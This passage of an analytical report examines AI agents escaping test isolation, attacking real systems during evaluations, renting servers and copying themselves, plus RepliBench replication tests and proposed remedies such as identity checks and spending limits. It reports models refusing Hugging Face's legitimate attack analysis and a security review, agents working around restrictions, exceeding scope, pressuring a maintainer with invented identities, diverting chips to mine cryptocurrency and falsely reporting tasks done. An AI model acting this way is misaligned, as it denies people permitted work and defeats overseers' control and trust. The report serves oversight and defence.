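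The repair in early July is the best evidence for the second reading. OpenAI fixed the flaw behind the June takeover, but within about a day of restarting the tests, agents had found another way out through the same service. If the service had had no outside connection, either flaw would have led only to other internal machines. The earlier models that gave up also fit this reading, since the way out existed and they failed to use it. Greater capability explains why agents escaped in 2026 and not before, but OpenAI was relying on a guarded connection as if it were an air gap.

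No outside reviewer has formally judged the containment. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but OpenAI wrote the report on them. Covino and colleagues point out that state AI laws would probably not require OpenAI to give fuller answers, because the incident likely falls below the laws' reporting thresholds.

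OpenAI's new rules bar high-risk tests from reaching the internet, directly or through another service, except for a store of cached web content that some tests need. Two independent layers of network controls enforce this, and OpenAI has removed the package service from the test environment. These changes bring the environment much closer to an air gap. OpenAI acknowledged in July that stricter controls would slow its research.

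### Tests that were connected by mistake or on purpose

Anthropic found a simpler case of missing isolation that same month. It reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. Anthropic later found a fourth incident and traced all four to tests built by the same outside partner.

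In one of them, according to IST, Claude Mythos 5 published a software package as part of its attack. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 computers whose owners had nothing to do with the test. The model's reasoning included the point that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but ended with the conclusion that the setting was staged. The false statement about isolation had given it a reason to continue. Telling a model that it is air-gapped when it isn't can therefore be worse than having an open connection that everyone knows about.

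Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts these incidents with a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which the model had internet access by design. AISI looked at 122 runs of its cyber tests and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, all in ten runs between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, most of them during one agent's sustained activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

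IST reports that, in the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. According to AISI's technical paper, as quoted by Willison, the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

The British agents were allowed to use the internet and misused it, so they did not have to escape. A stronger sandbox would have made no difference unless AISI had also removed their internet access. If the agents were to keep that access, AISI needed to limit what they could do online and have someone watching who could stop them. IST found the same weaknesses in the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK cases: the testers had switched off some safety classifiers, no one was monitoring in real time, and the agents had some path to the internet.

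In October, Anthropic reported more cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, during evaluations and internal use. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

### Why isolation does not work for a model in use

Testers can often use copies of outside systems instead of the real ones. They can build an imitation website for an agent to attack, or store the software packages it will need. Most of the test still works, but it loses some realism, and a test of how an agent behaves on the live web may not be worth running on an imitation.

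A model in use has to be connected to its customers, and an agent that books travel or maintains software also has to reach other companies' systems. OpenAI therefore could not have air-gapped the commercial version of GPT-5.6 Sol and still sold it. The model went on general release in July, the same month that OpenAI was trying to keep another version off the internet.

Developers therefore rely on access controls for their products. OpenAI uses classifiers, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. After the incident, it tried some of these controls on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its coding product cut the rate at which models compromised systems outside the task by more than 99%. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI checked.

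These results are encouraging, but OpenAI obtained them itself, after it knew what to look for. Even a small remaining rate matters with so many agents. As a rough illustration, 1% of the 700 agents that joined the attack is seven, and a single agent found the way into Hugging Face's servers that the others then copied.

OpenAI could not have left all of these access controls on during the test, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. A test of maximum capability depends instead on isolation, which a product gives up in favor of access controls. In July, OpenAI switched off the access controls without having fully built the isolation.

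Monitoring is useful in both situations. OpenAI says that its current system, which monitors models' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But staff had already traced alerts on 27 June and 5 July to the test, and they either let it continue or restarted it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm.

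### The model that Hugging Face could run itself

Access controls hindered Hugging Face's own investigation of the attack. The company wanted AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company first sent the material to leading hosted models, whose safeguards blocked the requests. The material contained real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish a company studying an attack from someone carrying one out. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

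Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. The analysis would normally take days, but Hugging Face finished it in hours, and none of the attack data or stolen credentials had to leave its systems. GLM-5.2 comes from Z.ai, one of the six Chinese companies that US agencies accused of large-scale distillation two months later.

This kind of refusal also affects routine security work. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* describes a team that asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to check its own open-source project for security problems. One model stopped early and the other proposed handing the job to a less capable model, so the team switched to others.

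Providers can reduce the problem by vetting defenders, but they have to do so before an emergency. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved security teams fuller use of its models, and Covino and colleagues want the US government to arrange similar access for its agencies and for operators of critical infrastructure. The provider or a government can still withdraw this kind of access, as happened to Fable's customers in June. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, where nobody could withdraw it. The company says it is not arguing against safeguards on hosted models, but it advises other defenders to have a capable model ready to run themselves.

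That advice is easier for an AI company to follow than for a hospital, which may have neither the chips nor the staff. A hospital could run an open model on rented machines, which would avoid the model provider's refusals but send the attack data to a cloud company. Attackers can run open models too, and Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Axios that removing a model's safeguards is "trivial".

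## AI agents that rent their own servers

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July worked largely from a machine that a stranger was renting. An agent with money can rent its own server like any other customer, without needing to break into anything. Two agents reportedly did so in the first half of 2026, both while working on tasks that a person had given them.

The first ran on OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model carry out long tasks on a computer. In February it rented a server, set up and funded a second "child" agent, and bought credit for using AI models. It paid in Bitcoin over Lightning, a network for small, fast Bitcoin payments. Roland Bewick, the developer who built the project, gave a first-hand account on the podcast episode *Self-Custody for You and Your AI*. Alby (2026) promoted the project as the first autonomous AI purchase recorded on the two services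 involved, though it also called it an experiment. The evidence comes from Bewick and his employer, Alby, which makes Bitcoin wallet software and has a commercial interest in the story. The claim is still plausible, since models could already handle cloud providers' websites and Bitcoin transactions in tests a year earlier. But Bewick had set out to make an agent do this, so the project is little evidence of whether one would do it unasked.

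*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes a second case, involving DN42, a hobbyist network whose members practise the techniques used to run the internet's backbone. On 9 May an account called JertLinc3522 introduced itself to DN42's members as "a friendly AI agent" whose user wanted an index of the network. The user had given it a key to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. It built far more infrastructure there than the job needed, and the user shut it down after about a day. An email to DN42's mailing list then reported an AWS bill of $6,531.30 and asked for donations in the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

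Logan Kelly, whose company Waxell sells controls for AI agents, checked how well the records support this account. The original request and the email are behind a sign-in or missing from the public archive, so the account depends on Lan Tian's write-up and the operator's statements. The operator later reported that AWS had cut the bill to $1,894, so "bankrupted" is an exaggeration. The operator also said that the agent had deployed the same template many times, duplicating servers and other services each time.

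At least one DN42 member suspected a scam from the start and thought the first message didn't read like an agent's. The request for donations fits that suspicion, but a scammer would have had little reason to tell potential donors that Amazon had forgiven most of the debt. The account is probably broadly true, but the bill is unconfirmed.

A third case looks similar but involved no rental. Alibaba's researchers reported that ROME, an agent model they were training, had diverted some of its training chips to mine cryptocurrency. ROME already had access to those chips, so checks on customers or limits on purchases would not have stopped it. Alibaba owned the machines, so it could deal with the problem by monitoring them.

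### A few text files and somebody else's model

An agent like Bewick's has two parts, which run in different places. The scaffold is the software, files and stored memory that turn a model into an agent. The model itself usually runs in its developer's data centre. The scaffold sends the model a description of the task and what has happened so far, and the model sends back the next step. The scaffold carries out that step on its own machine, then sends the model the result to get the next one. These messages go through the same API that any other customer's software uses.

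The scaffold's software is the same for everyone and free to download. A handful of text files make one agent different from another. Bau Lab, a research lab that runs several OpenClaw agents, describes one of these files, SOUL.md, in *OpenClaw AI Agents*. The file sets out the agent's personality, values and way of communicating, and the agent reads it at the start of every session. *Agents Unleashed* lists other files that hold information about the user and the agent. According to a guide from the hosting company LumaDock, a machine needs only 512 megabytes of memory to start OpenClaw, less than most phones have.

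An agent that runs on a hosted model is easy to copy. The post *Personality Self-Replicators*, published on the forum LessWrong in March 2026, describes a hypothetical user called Alice who tells her agent, BobClaw, to copy itself. While she sleeps, the agent uses her hosting account to rent a server, installs OpenClaw, copies its files across and starts the new agent. Both agents now have the same personality and aims, and send their requests to the same hosted model.

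The post puts the files that make an agent unique at about 50 kilobytes and the weights of a large model at about a terabyte, or 20 million times as much. A cap on data leaving the model developer's servers would not apply to the agent's files, because they are on Alice's rented server. Even if it did, a cap that would delay a thief of the weights for six weeks would delay these files for only a fraction of a second. The agent can spread even if every protection around the weights works, because a copy needs only the access to the model that the developer sells, not the weights themselves.

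### Who can cut the agent off

This dependence also makes the agent vulnerable, because several companies have to keep serving it.

| What the agent needs | Who can withdraw it | What the agent might do next |
|---|---|---|
| A server for its files | The hosting company | Start again from a copy elsewhere |
| A model to do the thinking | The model provider | Switch to another provider or an open model |
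| Money | The card company, or sellers who refuse its payments | Earn more, or get it from a person |

The simplest remedy is for the hosting company to switch off the server, which stops that copy of the agent. According to *Personality Self-Replicators*, this works well while the agent uses an ordinary host and someone can see what it is doing, but less well if the agent hides or runs on a network of machines with no single owner. Moltbunker, a project that promised agents such a network, partly prompted the post, though the post describes Moltbunker itself as probably a cryptocurrency scam.

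The model provider can stop more copies at once. If a thousand copies use the same API account, closing it stops them all, wherever their servers are. But the provider first has to find the account. An agent's requests look much like those of any program that uses a model, and the agent may buy access through an intermediary. Bewick's agent bought its credit from a reseller that requires no account. The developer of the underlying model would see only the reseller, as Anthropic did when Chinese laboratories used resellers to reach Claude. The developer could cut off the reseller, but the reseller's other customers would lose access too.

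An agent that loses access to one model can also move to another and keep its files. In the *Persona self replication experiment* of April 2026, researchers had a persona running on OpenAI's GPT-4o direct its own transfer to Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The original struggled to tell the copy from itself. However, a model's judgment of how closely a copy resembles it is weak evidence, and the persona had started on weights that the researchers had trained to support it. An OpenClaw agent doesn't need such a close copy, because it can continue from its notes even if its character changes.

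The provider's power therefore matters less as more models become able to do the work. In March, the post's author thought the few companies with good enough models were a very strong point of intervention. A reader who was running an OpenClaw agent agreed that the danger was low at the time, because the best models were expensive and kept stopping to ask permission. The reader expected this to change in six to nine months, once open models matched Claude Opus 4.6.

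Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, scored above a version of Opus in Moonshot's own tests. No single company can now withdraw every model capable of running an agent that rents its own servers. K3 is too big for a cheap server, though, so most agents would have to use it through a hosting company, which could also refuse to serve them. Cutting off an agent is still possible, but several companies in several countries may now have to act.

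An agent's money is easy to cut off if it pays by credit card, but nobody can freeze a Bitcoin wallet whose key the agent holds. Another reader of the post pointed out that cryptocurrency leaves a public trail and would be very hard for an agent to launder. This is less true of Lightning, which does not record each payment on Bitcoin's public ledger. But a seller still has to accept the payment and deliver the service, so sellers are easier to regulate than the wallet.

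#### Would it matter if they spread?

*Personality Self-Replicators* compares these agents to computer viruses and says they are unlikely to threaten civilisation. The likely harms are scams, phishing, spam and wasted computing power. The paper warns, however, that the agents could evolve. Copies would differ slightly as agents edited their own files, and the versions best at surviving would become more common. The agents could also plan some of the changes themselves. Police in eight countries took down the Emotet malware network in 2021, and it was spreading again within a year, even though its code could not redesign itself.

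This argument holds only if copies survive long enough to make more copies, and many lineages of living things have died out. An agent has to pay for its server and its model, while a computer virus uses its victims' machines for free. In the replies, the author put the chance of serious harm during 2026 below 20%, excluding scams that people start. Some readers hoped that the first such agents would be clumsy and so give the authorities practice. That hope is reasonable if hosts and model providers use the time to prepare, as the author asks in the post.

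### What models could do in tests

The best public measurements come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which introduced a set of tests called RepliBench in April 2025. AISI started with an AI system that copies itself across the internet and worked backwards to four abilities it would need: obtaining its own weights, running itself on new machines, getting money or computing power, and keeping its access while avoiding human control. AISI divided these into 20 families of tasks. Its *RepliBench* page gives the number of individual tasks as 86 in a diagram but 65 in the text.

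In one family of tasks, the model has to open an AWS account and pass simulated email and text message checks. In others, it has to get a file of model weights past security measures or build a system for controlling many machines at once. AISI ran all the tasks in a sandbox and used imitations of outside services where possible.

It tested seven leading models. The best had a score above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine of the 20 when it faced only the hardest version of each task. The score is "pass@10", the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, which is a generous standard. If p is the chance of success on a single attempt and the attempts are independent, the model reaches 50% when

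1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.5, so p ≈ 0.067.

A model that fails 14 times out of 15 can therefore pass. This is appropriate for a warning system, because an agent on the internet can often try again. Passing does not mean the model could do these things reliably.

The models were good at tasks with a clear interface, such as navigating cloud providers' websites, renting machines of the right size and sending cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They had more trouble getting past realistic defences around model weights and setting up copies that would keep running.

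The models completely failed the identity check, which required a selfie and a matching photograph of a fake identity card that would fool a simple know-your-customer system. Many models tried to draw the card with a few lines of code, and the results looked nothing like a real one. AISI expected models to improve considerably because better image generators had come out since it ran the test.

Some failures may have understated what the models could do. Models sometimes reported finishing a task without having done anything, skipped parts that seemed unethical, or noticed the simulation and refused to continue. Passing every task separately would not prove that a model could complete them all in sequence against real companies. AISI claims only that a model that cannot do the individual tasks probably cannot complete the full sequence.

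BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* reports that success on AISI's simplified replication tests rose from under 5% in 2023 to more than 60% by mid-2025. It lists passing identity checks among the tasks at which models were improving. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that several of the abilities RepliBench measures were improving, "but only in controlled, simplified environments". AISI still thought real-world replication was unlikely. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the security lab Palisade Research reported in 2026 that agents' success rate at copying themselves without permission onto weakly defended test machines had risen from 6% to 81% in a year.

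Most of this research is about AI systems that take a model's weights with them. Copying only the scaffold, a version of which RepliBench includes, is easier. An agent that does this doesn't need the first of AISI's four abilities, obtaining the weights, and the second is far simpler because the new machine does not have to run a model. The agent still has to get resources, which models already did well at except for identity checks, and stay in operation. Bewick's agent avoided identity checks by using sellers that had none. The 2025 tests therefore probably made such agents seem further off than they were.

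### Whose identity does a provider check?

Agents can end up with a server in at least three ways, and a know-your-customer check does something different in each.

An identity check helps most when an agent applies for an account itself, pretending to be a person. Bewick argues that agents need services without such checks because they cannot upload identity documents or get past the puzzles that websites use to block automated programs. Fake documents will probably get better, so a provider that relies on a photograph of a card will need something harder to forge, such as a live video call or a bank's confirmation. Honest customers would find these more intrusive. A person can also pass the check and then hand the account over to an agent.

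The customer may instead be a company whose agents rent machines every day as part of ordinary software work. The provider can verify the company's registration and owners, and it knows whom to contact if something goes wrong. But only the company's own records can show whether an employee or an agent ordered a particular server, and whether the company knows about it. Checking ownership also does little against a person who sets up a company so that an agent can rent servers under a respectable name.

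In the DN42 case, the agent used its operator's account. Even a thorough passport check by Amazon would not have changed what happened, because the operator was a real customer who had given the agent a valid key. The check would still have had some value afterwards, because somebody had to pay. According to Lan Tian, the operator noticed the problem when several charges arrived on a credit card.

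Investigators can't use an identity check to trace an AI agent to its operator if the agent is using a stolen account. In the Hugging Face attack, a check would have led them to the victim whose rented machine the agents had taken over.

The identity checks that Anthropic announced in June also leave a gap, because they covered consumer accounts but not the developer platform through which an OpenClaw agent reaches Claude. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required American cloud infrastructure companies and their resellers to check only foreign customers. It might have required a name for a server rented by a foreign customer, but it would not have covered a small foreign host that takes Bitcoin.

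On this evidence, identity checks work well for finding someone responsible but poorly for detecting an agent. They would be more useful if providers repeated them when an account's behaviour changed. *Personality Self-Replicators* similarly suggests that payment firms could ask for more proof of identity when an account starts to look as if an agent is using it.

### Rentals too small for the chip rules

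A standard server with eight H100s has

8 × 15,832 = 126,656 TPP,

which is about 1% of the threshold in the November rule on remote access. The server that holds an agent's files needs no AI chip and counts for nothing at all. The rule also asks where the customer has its headquarters, and an agent has none, so officials would have to find the person or company behind it.

The rule is meant to keep large amounts of computing power from Chinese developers, so none of this is a flaw in it. Eight H100s running for a year at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed perform about 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the EU's threshold for the most powerful models. That is too little to train a leading model, so small rentals matter very little for the rule's purpose unless a developer combines very many of them.

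Small rentals matter more for agents, because an agent's abilities depend on a model that somebody else has already trained. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, enough to hold an open model of about 600 billion parameters at one byte each, with a little memory left to run it. That server could run the model for several agents, and no hosted-model provider could cut them off. An agent's owner would need 95 of these servers to cross the American threshold, and need not keep them in one data centre.

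Lowering the threshold would be a bad solution. A limit low enough to include one eight-chip server would also include university laboratories, start-ups and hospitals, and it would still miss every agent that uses a hosted model. Computing power is also a poor measure of how harmful an agent is. A scam run on a server less powerful than a phone can do more harm than a large research project that uses a thousand chips. For small rentals, it makes more sense to look at what the account does, such as opening many new servers or sending large numbers of messages, than at how many chips it rents.

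### Four proposed remedies

#### Agent identifiers

An agent could carry an identifier that lets a website or cloud company see who is responsible for it. In the replies to *Personality Self-Replicators*, the author sketched how this could work for agents that defend against harmful ones. A recognised organisation would use a secret key to sign a message containing the agent's unique number and the time. Anyone could verify the signature. It would expire after a fixed period, so an agent that had gone wrong could not use it for long.

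The main objection to agent identifiers is that a harmful agent would leave its identifier off. Identifiers would be useful only if providers refused to serve software without one, and then ordinary programs, and perhaps people, would have to prove that they were not agents. If the credential is stored among the agent's files, any copy of the agent will also have it, so its signature would have to be tied to a particular server.

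One reader, who works on a registry of more than 130,000 agents, prefers to judge an agent by the history of its wallet address. Anyone can create 99 addresses in half a minute, but none of them will have a two-year history. An address's age is harder to fake than a name, though relying on it puts every honest newcomer at a disadvantage.

#### Spending limits

A spending limit would have helped the DN42 operator most directly, but the kind that many customers know about, AWS's budget tool, is too slow. AWS says the tool updates up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that costs can pass the limit before any alert goes out. If the agent spent its $6,531 evenly over 24 hours, it spent about $272 an hour, or roughly $2,200 to $3,300 between updates. The tool can also block new resources automatically once spending reaches a set level, but it relies on the same delayed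 figures. Outsiders don't know whether the operator had set up any of these controls.

Limits work better when they apply before a purchase. Kelly points out that AWS customers can set which services an account may use and how many machines it may have, and AWS then immediately refuses requests beyond those limits. Lightning Labs' *The Agents Are Here and They Want to Transact* (2026) describes Bitcoin payment credentials that let an agent spend only the budget its owner has granted. Limits on model use would not have helped with the DN42 agent, because it spent its money on servers. Kelly would also like a separate budget for each task, so that stopping one agent does not stop everything else on the account. Kelly's company sells a product for controlling agents' actions, but the reasoning does not depend on that product. Kelly acknowledges that such a product can control only the requests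 that pass through it, so an agent that still has its own cloud key can bypass it.

Spending limits protect the person who pays, but they do less to protect everyone else. An agent can send spam from a cheap server on a tiny budget, and an owner who wants the agent to spread will not set a limit. A child agent with its own wallet also has its own budget, unless the parent's limit covers all the money it passes on.

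#### Liable account holders

If the law made account holders responsible for whatever their agents did, people would have a reason to set those limits and read their alerts. Providers would not have to work out whether a person or a program had entered a command. The DN42 operator stopped the agent because of the cost, which suggests that bills influence behaviour.

But liability only works if a court can find someone who is able to pay. The Bitcoin services in Bewick's project did not ask for identification, so a victim of a similar agent might have nobody to sue. The DN42 operator, faced with a bill of a few thousand dollars, asked strangers for donations, and Amazon reportedly waived about 71% of the bill. This was kind to a customer who had made a mistake, but it left Amazon with most of the cost even though it was not at fault. Strict liability would be harsh on beginners, who are most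 likely to misjudge what an agent will do. It would be easier to defend if hosts first had to offer a hard spending limit that is on by default.

Services that sell servers anonymously could themselves be held liable when they ignore complaints. That would give them a reason to identify their customers, but some of those customers came for privacy and would lose it. A host in another country might also ignore the rule.

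#### Shared alerts between providers

When an AI agent rents a server to copy itself, the hosting company sees a new server that keeps calling a language model, the model provider sees long conversations with no person in them, and the payment firm sees a series of small purchases. Each of these is ordinary by itself, but together they might reveal the agent. *Personality Self-Replicators* recommends that all three kinds of company plan how to detect such agents. Sharing alerts would be a natural next step, because a warning from one company could stop the agent from moving to another.

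But legitimate software does the same things. A fast-growing start-up also rents servers, copies files to them and makes thousands of model requests an hour. If one company wrongly reports it and the others act on the report, the start-up could lose access to its servers, model and payments on the same day. Sharing information also raises the same privacy problem as when developers compare records to catch distillation.

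Providers could reduce the damage by sharing only confirmed cases, with the evidence, and by giving the account holder a quick way to object. They could also pause an account before deleting anything. These steps would be slower than automatic blocking, and an agent can copy 50 kilobytes to a new host in less than a second. But they would have been fast enough for the two agents known so far, both of which had an identifiable person behind them.
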